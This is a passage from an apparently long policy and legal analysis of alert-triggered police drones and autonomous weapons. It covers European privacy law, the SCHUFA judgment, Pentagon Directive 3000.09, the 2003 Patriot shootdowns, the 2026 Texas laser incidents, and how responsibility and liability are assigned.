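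In Europe, by contrast, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both allow a public authority to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Filming identifiable people also counts as processing personal data, even on a public street.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which each country puts into its own law, covers police when they process data to prevent or investigate crime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private security firms and usually fire services.

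Necessity means asking whether something less intrusive would work nearly as well. If a street camera already covers an alley, an analyst can look at its video before anyone sends a drone. Proportionality compares the benefit with the intrusion on everyone the drone films. At the rate New York's auditors found in June 2023, police would make nearly eight flights for each shooting they confirmed. A force might justify that many flights on a street with frequent shootings, but it would struggle to justify them across a whole city.

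French courts have applied these rules strictly. In 2020, the highest administrative court ordered the Paris police to stop using drones to enforce coronavirus restrictions, because no legal text authorised the data processing. Parliament then passed a law under which a prefect, the state's local representative, authorises police flights. In January 2022, the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have let police fly for up to four hours in an emergency without the prefect's authorisation, partly because it wasn't limited to particularly serious cases. French police therefore could not assume that a gunshot alert allowed them to launch a drone before getting authorisation.

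The microphones can fail the same test. In July 2024, an administrative court in Orléans ruled against the city's use of sound sensors attached to street cameras to detect unusual noises. A similar ruling could end another French city's project before it buys a drone, though an American city would hardly expect to lose on that point.

### Whether an alert can itself be an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and laws that include suitable safeguards. For police, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives them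 at least a right to human intervention.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21) weakened an argument that a police force might make, that neither article matters as long as an officer makes the final decision to stop someone. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give the details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

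The judges interpreted the word "decision" broadly, so that it could include calculating a score. They found that the calculation was solely automated, since it was a form of profiling. They also considered how the score affected the woman. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

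They also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from the company that had calculated the score, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how the calculation worked. A police force that buys alerts from a private vendor could leave the people it stops in the same position.

The argument for applying SCHUFA to automatic launch is that the drone leaves its dock every time the software classifies a sound as gunfire, so the launch draws on the software's output at least as strongly as any lender could draw on a credit score. The launch is still automatic if an officer watches the video later. Having an operator click "approve" on every alert would make little difference, because the lender's staff also had a formal power to decide.

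The argument against it is that a credit score is about one person, whereas a gunshot alert is about a place. The alert doesn't evaluate anyone and need not contain personal data. The two runners become identifiable only when the drone films them. The objection is strong for microphones and smoke detectors but weak for plate readers, whose alerts identify a particular vehicle and often lead to its owner.

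Even if the alert is a decision about the runners, it must also affect them significantly. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, the test is whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A few minutes of video from an alley probably doesn't meet that standard if nobody acts on it and the police soon delete it. A drone that returned to the same block every week might meet it, especially if residents stopped using their yards.

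A stop clearly can affect someone significantly, but it is harder to say that the alert decided it. In Chicago, police documented a stop after only 2.1% of alerts, whereas the refusals in SCHUFA were nearly automatic. A plate alert could be different if officers stopped almost every car the system flagged. A force can check its own records to see how often each type of alert leads to a stop. The higher that rate, the closer the alert comes to being the decision.

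SCHUFA interpreted the GDPR, not the police directive, but their wording is similar enough that a court could use the same reasoning for both. Article 11 probably doesn't forbid a brief automatic launch on a gunshot alert. It is much more likely to apply if the drone automatically follows a person or car and officers usually stop whoever it follows. The EU AI Act may add requirements for human oversight.

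A ruling on airline passengers suggests that a person should review an alert before an officer acts on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered software that checks travellers' data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Staff who reviewed its matches in 2018 and 2019 had rejected at least five out of six. The court required a person to review each match before the authorities took any action that had an adverse legal effect on the traveller. The two runners can't use a right to human intervention if they don't know that an alert exists, so the review helps them only if it happens before an officer stops them.

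## Deciding when tasking becomes a use of force

The police drones described so far carry only cameras, so any force that follows an alert comes from officers. Other machines can do harm themselves. Tasking becomes a use of force when the machine's job includes injuring a person or disabling or destroying an object. A person should normally make a new decision at that point, because an attack usually requires stronger evidence than sending a camera to look.

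Tasking an unarmed machine can be a use of force. Some counter-drone systems jam a drone's radio signals, and others ram it with a small drone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). In December 2025, Congress agreed to let some state and local police take down drones if they have the proper training. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a department without that authority could commit a crime by disabling one. If a city connects its drone-detection radar to a jammer, an alert that used to launch a drone could instead bring down a hobbyist's drone or one of the city's own.

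### How permitted steps can add up to an attack

The US military's main policy on this subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

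Suppose a ground sensor in a war zone reports what sounds like a mortar. A drone flies over and films a truck, and software labels the truck a likely mortar carrier. The table shows how the directive would classify each step.

| Step | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
| The alert sends an unarmed drone to film the area | Outside the directive |
| The weapon's software cues the truck to an operator as a possible target | Semi-autonomous |
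| The operator selects that truck, and a missile steers itself there | Semi-autonomous |
| The operator permits attacks on any truck of that type, and the weapon picks one | Autonomous |
| The weapon picks and attacks a truck while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising |

The third and fourth rows differ in how specifically a person selects the targets. An operator can select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but a general type of vehicle doesn't count as a group. A commander who approves a type of vehicle in advance has therefore authorised an autonomous weapon.

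A different weakness in the third row is that the operator may see only what the alert, the drone and the software supply, all of which may depend on the first detection. Several microphones can similarly mistake the same firework for gunfire. If the system then offers a missile that is already in range, selecting the truck can feel like completing a job that somebody else approved. The operator needs to know that this selection is the first decision to attack.

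### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. A commander can exercise judgment before an attack, by deciding where and for how long to switch a weapon on. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input.

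The directive requires approval for most autonomous weapons from three senior officials before formal development and from three before use in the field. It exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend a staffed base against objects, such as missiles, when an attack comes too fast or in too great a number. It also exempts systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, which would probably include many drone jammers. Exempt systems still need testing and legal review. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

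Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also notes that the directive's 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 text may soon be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September without a widely reported new edition, so anyone relying on the directive should check for one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

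The Pentagon's separate doctrine on choosing targets, which it revised without announcement in April 2026, suggests where policy is heading. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so people would supervise actions instead of approving them. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This may well describe current practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it.

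### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, but it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. So the person operating it may not know what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

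A landmine is a crude example, because pressure on a sensor sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The directive excludes mines. In the mortar example, the two definitions mostly agree. If an operator looks at the video and chooses the truck, neither definition treats the weapon as autonomous, even if software does everything else.

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended that states restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure a person can step in and switch them off in time.

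The main disagreement with American policy is over the ban on targeting people. The directive allows an autonomous weapon that targets people if it passes the senior review. Both positions can allow a missile-defence system that shoots down incoming rockets.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's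 *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its war with Russia, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Citing The Guardian, it adds that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct stricter limits.

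The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations when it came before a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out. The UN's disarmament chief called the Geneva result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

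### Applying the law of targeting to a remote alert

Humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and sets three main tests for an attack in an armed conflict. Suppose the drone in the mortar example finds three men standing beside the truck.

The first test is distinction. Attackers may target fighters and military objects, but not civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. The sensor detected a sound and its location, but can't identify anyone there. The mortar crew may have driven off before the drone arrived, leaving three farmers who came to see what the noise was. Being near the sound doesn't link the farmers to the mortar fire, just as it doesn't link the two runners to a shooting. If doubt remains about whether they are civilians, the attacker must treat them as civilians.

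The second test is proportionality. The attacker must not launch a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An alert doesn't show who is in the house behind the truck. The advantage can also shrink within minutes, because destroying a truck after its crew has carried the mortar away achieves much less. Somebody has to make this comparison with information from just before the strike, so an approval a commander gave when the alert came in may be out of date.

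The third test is whether attackers take precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a method that reduces harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If an unarmed drone can watch for another five minutes without endangering anyone, a commander who fires on the alert alone will find it hard to argue that verification wasn't feasible. The link to the weapon must also be able to carry a cancellation for as long as the weapon can still abort.

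The formula for deciding when to launch a camera drone is a poor guide to deciding when to strike, because the law doesn't let a commander choose how to weigh the two possible mistakes and then strike whenever the probability is high enough. The commander must also verify the target and treat people as civilians when in doubt. Under the formula, if killing three farmers were 99 times as bad as letting a mortar crew escape, a strike would be justified whenever the probability that the people were a mortar crew exceeded 99%.

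These military rules apply only in armed conflict, so a city can't use them to justify arming its drones. American police may use deadly force on a fleeing suspect only with probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a serious threat of death or injury. A gunshot alert and a video of somebody running fall far short of that standard.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies objects on radar and can fire at them automatically, or the crew can decide whether to fire.

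On 23 March 2003, an air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado returning from a mission for a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They asked the aircraft for its electronic identification code, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men aboard.

The British board of inquiry found that several checks had failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that might have recognised the aircraft. Patriot's criteria for this type of missile were broad enough to match a descending aircraft because they covered weapons from all over the world, few of which Iraq had. The battery was also still waiting for equipment to connect it to the wider air picture. The board thought that if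 the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

A crew member approved that launch, so approval alone wasn't enough. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training on false alarms.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons by the former soldier Paul Scharre, an officer had ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready" in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. Keeping the launchers on standby had been the human check on firing, and the officer removed it without meaning to authorise a shot. A city could make a similar, smaller mistake if returning a drone to service also released every alert queued for it.

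In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement in and control over the Patriot missile system. Its figures show how a low error rate can mislead when real targets are rare, as with gunshots. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

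### The Texas laser incidents of 2026

In February 2026, US agencies twice misidentified objects near the Mexican border and fired a high-energy laser at them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the laser fired automatically.

In the first case, the Pentagon allowed Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to fire a laser at what officers took for a Mexican cartel's drone near El Paso. The object now appears to have been a foil party balloon, according to a US official cited in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). The official said CBP had shot it down, while the Los Angeles Times reports that the laser hit nothing. The administration publicly blamed a cartel drone, but the local member of Congress disputed this.

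The officers fired the laser without establishing what the object was, and before aviation officials had finished considering the risk to aircraft. FAA and Pentagon officials were due to meet on 20 February to review the laser's effects (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026, *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*). The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that CBP had told the FAA about a ten-day window for using the laser but did not inform it of the shot. The FAA closed the airspace over the city up to about 18,000 feet, announcing a ten-day ban but lifting it after about eight hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

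A call to the FAA could have made the shot safer for airliners, but it probably wouldn't have identified the balloon. The officers needed a better look to do that. They had reason to expect drones, since officials counted more than 27,000 near the border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. A high count makes any one object more likely to be a drone, but it is little help in judging whether that drone is dangerous.

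About two weeks later, the military shot down a drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso. Members of Congress whom the government had notified said it belonged to CBP. The agencies confirmed in a joint statement that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

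CBP had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be in the area before a military laser downed it, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The same problem arose at Gatwick, but without a weapon. A shared record of friendly flights could have prevented the error in Texas. The military should also have been required to check with CBP before firing, because a drone missing from that record isn't necessarily hostile.

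Pentagon officials maintained the law required them to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval, according to AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone*. On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon after an assessment found that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agreement allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, which reduces the need for emergency closures, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). These measures address the danger to airliners, but the laser could still destroy the wrong drone.

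The military resumed firing in August and downed 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Officials credit regular coordination with the FAA for keeping civilians safe and report a fall of about 75% in drones probing the border in the Rio Grande Valley. Two weeks is too short to establish that the laser caused the fall. The public would also need to know whose drones were downed to judge whether identification has improved.

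### When there is no time to ask

The best argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for human approval is that some attacks leave no time for a person to decide. A rocket travelling at 600 metres a second that appears on radar 12 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If the defender waits for approval, everyone on the base could die. The target is an object, its path shows where it is going, and the defender can limit the weapon to a small area of sky.

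Large numbers of drones, like high speed, can leave an operator too little time to decide. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover three kilometres, which is long enough for one decision. If ten approach together and each decision takes 15 seconds, the operator will have dealt with only six by the time the rest arrive.

Current American policy gives more weight to the risk of delay. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also wanted lawyers to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum is mainly about getting equipment to troops faster and doesn't change the rules for using it. Delay can kill, which is a reason to ask how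 much delay a check would cause, and a call to CBP might take a minute.

The case for prior approval is that a person can find out things the sensor can't, such as whether another agency has a drone in the area, and that a named person has to answer for the decision to use force. The Patriot and Texas laser incidents show that approval doesn't guarantee a good decision or a correct identification, and research on how people review automated recommendations gives further reason for caution. But removing the operator wouldn't have fixed the missing codes or the military's failure to identify the drone's owner, and it would have removed the last chance for someone to notice these problems.

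Automatic defensive fire is easiest to justify against incoming objects, when waiting for approval would probably mean being hit. Friendly aircraft should be absent or reliably identifiable, and a supervisor should be able to stop the firing. Permission to fire automatically should end when the attack does, because a setting chosen for a barrage can cause the system to shoot down friendly aircraft returning afterwards.

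The balloon at El Paso didn't meet these conditions, and a strike prompted by a distant sensor will seldom meet them. In the mortar example, the drone's video shows nothing flying towards anyone. Even if the mortar might fire again, the commander usually has time to ask who the three men are.

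## Assigning responsibility before the first launch

When software launches a drone in response to an alert, people have already decided that it should, and their decision covers many flights. A police commander who writes a rule for automatic launches cannot know what will cause each bang, but can estimate how many flights fireworks will trigger and choose a narrower rule.

A dispatcher who sends a drone to the firework case can later explain why that alert seemed convincing. After an automatic launch, the city can only explain why it accepted a rule that would send a certain number of drones to fireworks each month, and only if somebody worked out that number.

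### Who decides what

| Person or body | What they decide | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor vendor | How much a sound must resemble gunfire to cause an alert | Error rates in tests and in other cities | The threshold, the software and any staff review |
| City council | Whether to buy the system and where to put it | Expected needless flights, if it asks | The budget, the sites and the conditions of approval |
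| Police commander | Which alerts launch a drone | What officers found after past alerts | The trigger rule, including switching it off |
| Company that links the systems | How an alert reaches the drone | How the link behaves when data is late or wrong | Automatic checks and cancellations |
| Pilot on duty | Whether to cancel or redirect a flight | The drone's position and video, but little about the sound | That flight |
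| Analyst | What to tell officers | The alert and the video | The wording of the message |
| Officers | Whether to stop anyone | The message and what they see | The stop |

The commander is usually the best person to hold responsible for the launches, because the commander can check the department's records of how earlier alerts turned out and can change the rule in a day. Failing to check those records does little to excuse the commander.

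American courts have long held people responsible for automatic devices they set up. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld $30,000 in damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The gun wounded a trespasser while they were away. The comparison with drones is limited because the gun did what the couple intended, while a city would not intend to send a drone to fireworks.

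### Whether anyone is responsible for a machine's mistake

Some philosophers argue that for certain machines nobody can fairly take the blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reasons as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
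3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society won't give up such machines, so it must find some new way to deal with the harm they cause.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory.

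Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he rules out each candidate for that responsibility. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong target, or if it has learned to make choices they couldn't foresee. It would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice the aircraft made for itself. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

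The weakest step in Matthias's argument is from the third premise to the fourth. A bus company that skips brake inspections can't predict which bus will crash, but it is still responsible for the crash because it chose to run the risk. A police commander likewise can't predict which firework will trigger a drone launch, but can control how often fireworks do so. Matthias dismisses this reply in a footnote because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. But people can be responsible for a risk they knew about and could have reduced, even if they couldn't rule out every error.

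Sparrow accepts much of this for simpler machines. He compares a weapon that is merely unpredictable to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts that some shells will miss. Gunshot-detection software is much closer to artillery than to his imaginary aircraft. Wood (2024) goes further in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that even with "autonomous" weapons, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows.

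Matthias's point about learning still matters, though. If a vendor's update makes the software more likely to mistake nail guns for gunfire, the system poses a greater risk than the commander accepted, and the commander may not know it has changed. The commander remains meaningfully responsible only if the vendor must announce updates and someone must test them and then approve the rule again.

A city also has to decide which person answers for the system. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command to assign responsibility, and a police department has a similar hierarchy. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone in a prestigious office agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This ensures that someone is answerable, but that person may have had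 no influence over the machine and could be a scapegoat. The arrangement is fairer if that person can change the launch rule or switch it off.

### Blaming the nearest person

If responsibility isn't assigned before launch, blame for an accident tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, which protects the technology's reputation.

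Her main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No control-room instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

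Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was at least partly deserved, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

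In the firework case, the pilot on duty is the most likely crumple zone, because aviation law puts a pilot in charge of every flight, including one that software started. If the pilot had five seconds to cancel and couldn't hear the recording, it would be unfair to blame the pilot for the launch. The analyst deserves more of the blame for the stop, because they chose to describe two people running as "fleeing a shooting". But if the department never taught its analysts how to report an unconfirmed alert, the department shares that blame. Before the first launch, a city can check what each person it might later discipline would know, how much time they would have to act, and what they could do.

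The opposite danger is that so many people contribute to a result that nobody seems responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the "problem of many hands." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that complex technology worsens the problem by making it harder to reconstruct who did what.

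Suppose a council approves a programme expecting five flights a day. A commander adds alerts for single gunshots, which doubles the number to ten. The vendor then lowers its threshold to miss fewer shootings, which raises the number to 15. On July 4 the alerts triple, and the city makes 45 flights. The council, the commander and the vendor can each defend their own decision, but none of them decided that 45 flights were acceptable, so somebody has to be responsible for the total.

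### Who can be sued in the United States

An injured person can sue for negligence by showing that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. A city usually pays for its employees' negligence at work, but state law gives it some immunity. Many states protect policy choices but not careless performance, so a city might be immune for deciding to launch on every alert but liable for skipping a propeller inspection. Automatic launch replaces a dispatcher's choice with a policy, which may make the decision to launch harder to sue over.

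Deadlines can also defeat a claim. In New York, someone who wants to sue a city for negligence must generally notify it within 90 days. The two runners might not learn by then that an alert led to the stop.

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a faulty design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. It suits a case about a drone's bad motor better than one about a false alert, because American courts disagree about whether software or a data service is a product. The law also mainly covers physical injury and damaged property, and the runners may have suffered neither. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, when an autonomous police device uses lethal force by mistake. That wouldn't help the runners either, but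 a legislature could extend the idea to anyone a police drone injures.

The runners' best claim is probably under Section 1983, the federal law that allows suits over violations of constitutional rights. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A written trigger rule is clearly a policy. But the rule only launches a drone, which is probably lawful, so the runners would have to show that city policy also caused the stop. They could do that easily if the city told officers to stop anyone filmed near an alert. Otherwise they would probably need to show that the city knew about similar stops and did nothing.

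Individual officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. In the firework case, the officers would say they relied on the analyst's message. The Supreme Court suggested in *Hensley* that officers who rely on an unjustified bulletin may have a good-faith defence, even though the stop is unlawful. The analyst could argue that no court had clearly ruled on a drone video combined with an alert. The city can't claim qualified immunity, but it can say it had no policy of stopping people who run. The runners could therefore suffer an unlawful stop and recover nothing. This is also a kind of responsibility gap, but it results from immunity law, and a legislature can close it. Colorado partly did so in 2020 by letting people sue police officers under state law without facing a qualified immunity defence. A wrongful stop in Pueblo might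 lead to compensation when the same stop elsewhere would not.

A case about a plate reader shows that officers can't always rely on a machine or on each other. In 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread one digit of Denise Green's license plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen GMC truck. The officers with the camera radioed in the match without verifying the blurry image. A sergeant stopped Green without checking the plate himself, and police held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful and refused to give the sergeant immunity at that stage. The city later settled for $495,000. The sergeant could have compared the plate with the alert in seconds. Officers responding in the firework case have no such simple check. That may help their defence, but it also gives them less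 reason to stop anyone.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

In the EU, someone injured by a product must prove that it was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that anybody was careless. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, keeps this principle and extends it to software. It applies to products first sold or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that an older drone may also come under the new rules if somebody substantially modifies or updates it after that date. A police force that connects its old drones to gunshot microphones in 2027 should therefore check which rules apply.

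Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, so gunshot-detection software on a vendor's servers is covered. The alerts it sends may also count as a component of the drone. Kociok's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that the German draft law could make the provider of a connected digital service strictly liable on that basis if the provider had agreed to the integration. A vendor that advertises the link to drones would struggle to deny having agreed to it.

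The company that connects the systems may also become liable, because anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* includes software updates and reconfigurations among the possible changes. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise from their own later updates, or from continued learning while the software is under their control. This is a partial legal answer to Matthias, because the manufacturer of his lift could no longer escape liability merely by showing that the lift had learned something new.

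The new rules also make it easier to get evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. Courts also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, which would help somebody hit by a falling drone. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

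Germany's version goes further by letting courts order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that aren't being sued, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A bystander who sues the drone's manufacturer could therefore seek records from the microphone vendor. An outside company may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption that the drone was defective.

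The directive covers death, injury, some property damage and the loss of some personal data. It covers psychological harm only when that harm is medically recognised and certified (Mondaq, *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*). A frightening stop or an invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself, so the runners would usually have to rely on national law about police misconduct or on their right to compensation for unlawful data processing. The directive leaves other national claims in place. A separate EU proposal on AI liability might have helped them, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

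Countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so a court may have to apply the old law. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping "excessively" from the test of difficulty, which would make the presumption easier to obtain.

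The United Kingdom is keeping its 1987 law for now, but Northern Ireland must adopt the directive. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has proposed treating software as a product and is taking comments until 14 January 2027.

### If the drone falls on a bystander

Suppose that a motor fails while the drone is filming the alley, the parachute doesn't open, and the drone breaks a bystander's collarbone.

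| Party | What it controlled | What it must explain | When it may have to pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | The trigger rule, the route and maintenance | Why a drone flew over people on one alert | If careless upkeep or operation caused the fall and no immunity applies | The rule, repair records and earlier faults |
| Pilot on duty | The flight after take-off | Whether there was time to steer away | Rarely in person, since the employer usually pays | Control inputs and the number of drones in the air |
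| Drone manufacturer | The motor, parachute and flight software | Why both safety systems failed | If a defect caused the fall | The wreckage, flight data and similar failures |
| Alert vendor | The software that classified the fireworks | Why it took them for gunfire | Only if a court links an alert defect to the injury | The recording, software version and test results |

The bystander should normally bring a claim against the drone's manufacturer and the city first. The drone would have stayed in its dock without the false alert, but its motor could also have failed on the way to a real shooting, so a court may decide that the motor caused the injury and the alert did not. A single false alert also doesn't prove that the detection software is defective, because nobody can expect it to be perfect. An error rate far above what the vendor promised would be stronger evidence.

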